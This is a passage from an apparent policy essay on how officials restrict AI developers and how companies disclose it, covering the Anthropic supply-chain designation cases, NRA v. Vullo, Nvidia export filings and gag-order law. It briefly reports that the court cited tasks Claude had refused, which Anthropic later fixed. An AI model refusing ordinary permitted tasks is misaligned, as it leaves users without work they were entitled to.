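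The main legal difference is that Section 4713 also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority applied this wording to Anthropic's training of Claude to decline certain tasks. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether a supplier alters its product out of malice or caution. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

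The courts also treated similar evidence differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the government had dropped its claim about deployed models in this case too, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send altered updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, though Anthropic later fixed those problems. Lin had considered one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

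On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government is not known to have appealed against Lin's August ruling.

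For now, other agencies may use Claude and military contractors may buy it for unrelated work, but the Pentagon can keep it out of defence projects. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may allow the same treatment of other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. Developers can still claim retaliation, but if almost any built-in safeguard counts as manipulation, an official who resents a critic will find it easier to give a lawful reason for excluding its products.

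### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order. The Supreme Court explained the limits on such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their dealings with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. In its complaint, the NRA alleged that she also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups.

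The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not threaten to use her powers to punish or suppress speech, even if she directs the threat at a company the speaker depends on. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's wording and tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. Lin cited the case when she rejected the argument that Anthropic's dispute was only about business.

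Under this test, officials can lawfully ask a developer to delay a model if the developer can refuse without being punished. Kessler's warning to uncooperative laboratories in July was closer to a threat, because he had the power to carry it out and his listeners had just seen that power used against Anthropic. But he was talking about companies that avoid a safety review, while *Vullo* protects speech. A developer could argue that publishing model weights is speech, as Daniel Bernstein did about source code, but the courts have not settled that question. The developer would have a much stronger case if an official threatened it for telling the public about a request.

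A company that wins such a case may still be unable to recover damages from the official responsible. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Nvidia's securities filings

Anthropic chose to make a public statement, but a publicly traded company is sometimes required to make one. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia's sales forecast, published two days earlier, included about $400 million of potential sales to China that the requirement put in doubt. Nvidia disclosed the restriction in a securities filing on 31 August, more than five weeks before the Commerce Department published its general rules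 on advanced chips on 7 October.

The same thing happened in 2025 with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. Officials told Nvidia about the new requirement on 9 April. On 15 April the company announced the requirement and warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and supply commitments it might not be able to use.

Nvidia told the public which chips and countries the restrictions covered and summarised the government's reason, which was possible military use in 2022 and possible use in a Chinese supercomputer in 2025. Nvidia did not publish the is-informed letters, so readers could not check their legal basis.

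Officials have less reason to resent such a filing than a critical statement, since the company can say that the law required it. But the duty to file depends on how much money is at stake for investors. A letter blocking an unreleased model may matter a great deal to the public but hardly affect the next quarter's revenue. Anthropic had not sold shares to the public as of June 2026, so this duty did not apply to it. If it lists its shares, it will probably have to disclose any order that threatens a large part of its sales.

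### Gag orders and numerical bands

Other companies are legally forbidden to speak. The FBI can demand customer records from a telephone or internet company with a national security letter, which does not need a judge's approval. The letter usually comes with an order not to reveal it. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider in New York, received one in 2004 and had to challenge it under the name John Doe.

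In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the gag could stand only with better protection for the recipient. The court suggested that the FBI tell recipients they had ten days to object. If a recipient objected, the FBI would have 30 days to ask a court to uphold the gag, and the court would have 60 days to decide. Judges also had to examine the government's reasons for secrecy instead of treating an official's certificate as conclusive. Merrill could not publicly identify himself until 2010.

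Since 2015 a federal law has let companies report how many national security demands they receive, but only in numerical bands. One option is to report a yearly total in bands of 100, so a company that received no demands reports the same 0 to 99 band as one that received 99. Twitter wanted to publish exact figures and sued in 2014, when similar limits already applied. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled for the government after reading classified evidence. It accepted that exact numbers could help foreign adversaries work out which services to avoid.

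No AI developer is known to be under a gag order of this kind. Nvidia and Anthropic both disclosed export letters, and neither is known to have faced a legal penalty for doing so. If Congress allowed officials to forbid such disclosures, *Doe v. Mukasey* would be the obvious starting point for a challenge. Letting companies report the number of orders they receive in broad ranges would be of little use, because only a few companies build the most capable models and nearly all of them would always report the lowest range. The Commerce Department could instead avoid identifying any company by publishing a yearly total of its is-informed letters across all industries, as the patent office does with secrecy orders.

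### Do statements make governments answerable?

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum, an obligation to explain and possible consequences, so a developer's public statement does not by itself make officials accountable. People also have to know that there is something to ask about. The 2026 cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Case in 2026 | Did a company reveal the restriction? | Did anyone sue or inquire? | Did officials explain themselves? | Consequences for the government |
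|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | Only in part, since Trump and Hegseth announced the bans | Anthropic sued twice, and many groups filed briefs | Yes, mostly in court | Lost one case and won the other |
| June export order | Yes, on the same day | A customer sued, and House members asked questions | In part, on social media and at a hearing | None imposed by a court or Congress |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | No known lawsuit over the limits | They published no criteria or results | None known |
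| Encryption weaknesses | No, the agencies spoke first | House Democrats had already asked for a briefing | Only in general terms | None known |

A developer's public statement has its greatest effect when it reveals that a restriction exists, as Anthropic's did in June. Amodei's statement in the Pentagon dispute revealed less, because Trump and Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic and so wanted everyone to know about the punishment.

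A developer's public statement can help an existing forum, such as a court, but it cannot create one. Legion could sue over the June order because it had lost access to tools it depended on, and it learned whom to sue from Anthropic's announcement. A researcher who merely disliked the order would have had no standing. Publicity also brings allies. In Lin's court, civil-liberties groups and the libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The docket compiled in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

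Officials often answer a public statement but choose what to say, whereas a court can oblige them to explain their decision. Michael called Lin's first ruling, issued in March, "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. He had to be more careful in court. On 17 March he declared under oath that Anthropic could alter or shut off Claude during a military operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government also had to put its file on the public docket, so anyone can now read the four-page memo. No court reached that stage over the June export order, and the evidence behind it is still mostly unknown.

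Lin suspended the measures within a month of Amodei's statement and cancelled most of them after six months. The other designation survived, and no official is known to have lost a job or paid damages. A lawsuit and criticism from both parties gave Commerce some reason to withdraw its June order, but nobody can show that either changed its decision. In both disputes the company was harmed more than the officials were.

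The claim that a developer's public statement makes officials accountable is partly true. A statement gives courts, legislators and customers information they can act on, and sometimes they do. Officials are accountable to those groups, but only as far as the law already allows. GPT-5.6 is the clearest counterexample, because OpenAI made a public statement but officials never explained how they chose the approved customers.

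### What a company leaves out

A developer decides which facts to publish. Anthropic's first statement about the June order, for example, left out the exploit code. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei's public statement of 26 February was measured, but in a memo to employees the next day he reportedly called the safety arrangements that OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater" and suggested that officials disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The public read this only because someone leaked the memo to The Information. A company has good reasons to be more polite in public, but readers of the February statement did not get Anthropic's full opinion of the government.

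Developers can also profit from their own version of events, since a company that defies the military on principle may attract customers and recruits who admire it. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's reputation could not have suffered, because its revenue had grown after the ban. She gave this little weight because her order had suspended the ban by then. Before the order, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. This makes it unlikely that Amodei spoke mainly for commercial advantage, though he may have expected a quicker settlement than he got.

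The opposite problem is that a developer may say nothing. A contractor that has watched the Pentagon blacklist a supplier might reasonably accept a private request and not disclose it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement in December did not mention the NSA's reported request for a pause in research. Both companies depend on the government in many ways, so outsiders cannot tell whether they stayed silent because they agreed, were being cautious or were protecting a real secret.

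The 2026 cases are also limited as evidence because they include only restrictions that somebody disclosed. If companies mostly stay silent when officials ask politely, these cases will make developers look more outspoken than they are. Nobody can estimate how many private requests have succeeded without becoming public.

A company can use the government as an excuse. Suppose a developer delays a model because its filters are not ready, then tells customers that officials asked for the delay. The officials might find it hard to correct this without revealing classified test results. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, but outsiders would have had trouble detecting it.

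### Joint statements

Some of these problems shrink when a company and the government issue joint or coordinated statements. Each can correct the other's mistakes, and neither can easily blame the other afterwards. The coordinated announcements about encryption in December gave organisations instructions before anyone had published a working attack. A public quarrel between the NSA and the developers would probably have caused more alarm and might have revealed more about the weaknesses.

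When developers and the government coordinate their public statements, the public loses its best-informed critics. During the June dispute, Anthropic and David Sacks contradicted each other about how serious the jailbreak was, and journalists and legislators could see which claims needed checking. In December, the developers and the agencies agreed on what to disclose before they spoke, and no insider had an evident reason to point out what was missing. The public could tell that it lacked the technical details, but not whether the government and the companies had disagreed about anything else.

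An outside reviewer could do the missing critic's job. British officials confirmed that the December discovery was valid, which was useful because they had not made it. Nobody asked them whether the American authorities and companies had disclosed enough, and they did not say.

### A duty to publish

If a government leaves disclosure to companies, they will report its restrictions unevenly. A listed company will reveal restrictions that cost its investors money, and a confident one may reveal those it wants to fight. A start-up that needs a federal contract may reveal nothing. What the public knows about its government's actions should not depend on which company received the order.

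Officials could instead be required to publish the existence of each restriction, its legal authority and the rule they applied. If immediate publication would be dangerous, they could delay it until a fixed date. They could withhold the technical evidence, and also the company's name if naming it would reveal a weakness. The developer could still dispute the official account, and readers would then have two versions to compare.

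A legal duty also gives judges something to enforce. Lin could fault Hegseth for failing to tell Congress about less intrusive measures because a statute required him to do so. Amodei's statement could not have created that requirement. But the duty is weaker if courts excuse officials who ignore it. In its account of Anthropic's petition, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the D.C. Circuit majority treated the procedural failings in the parallel case as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.
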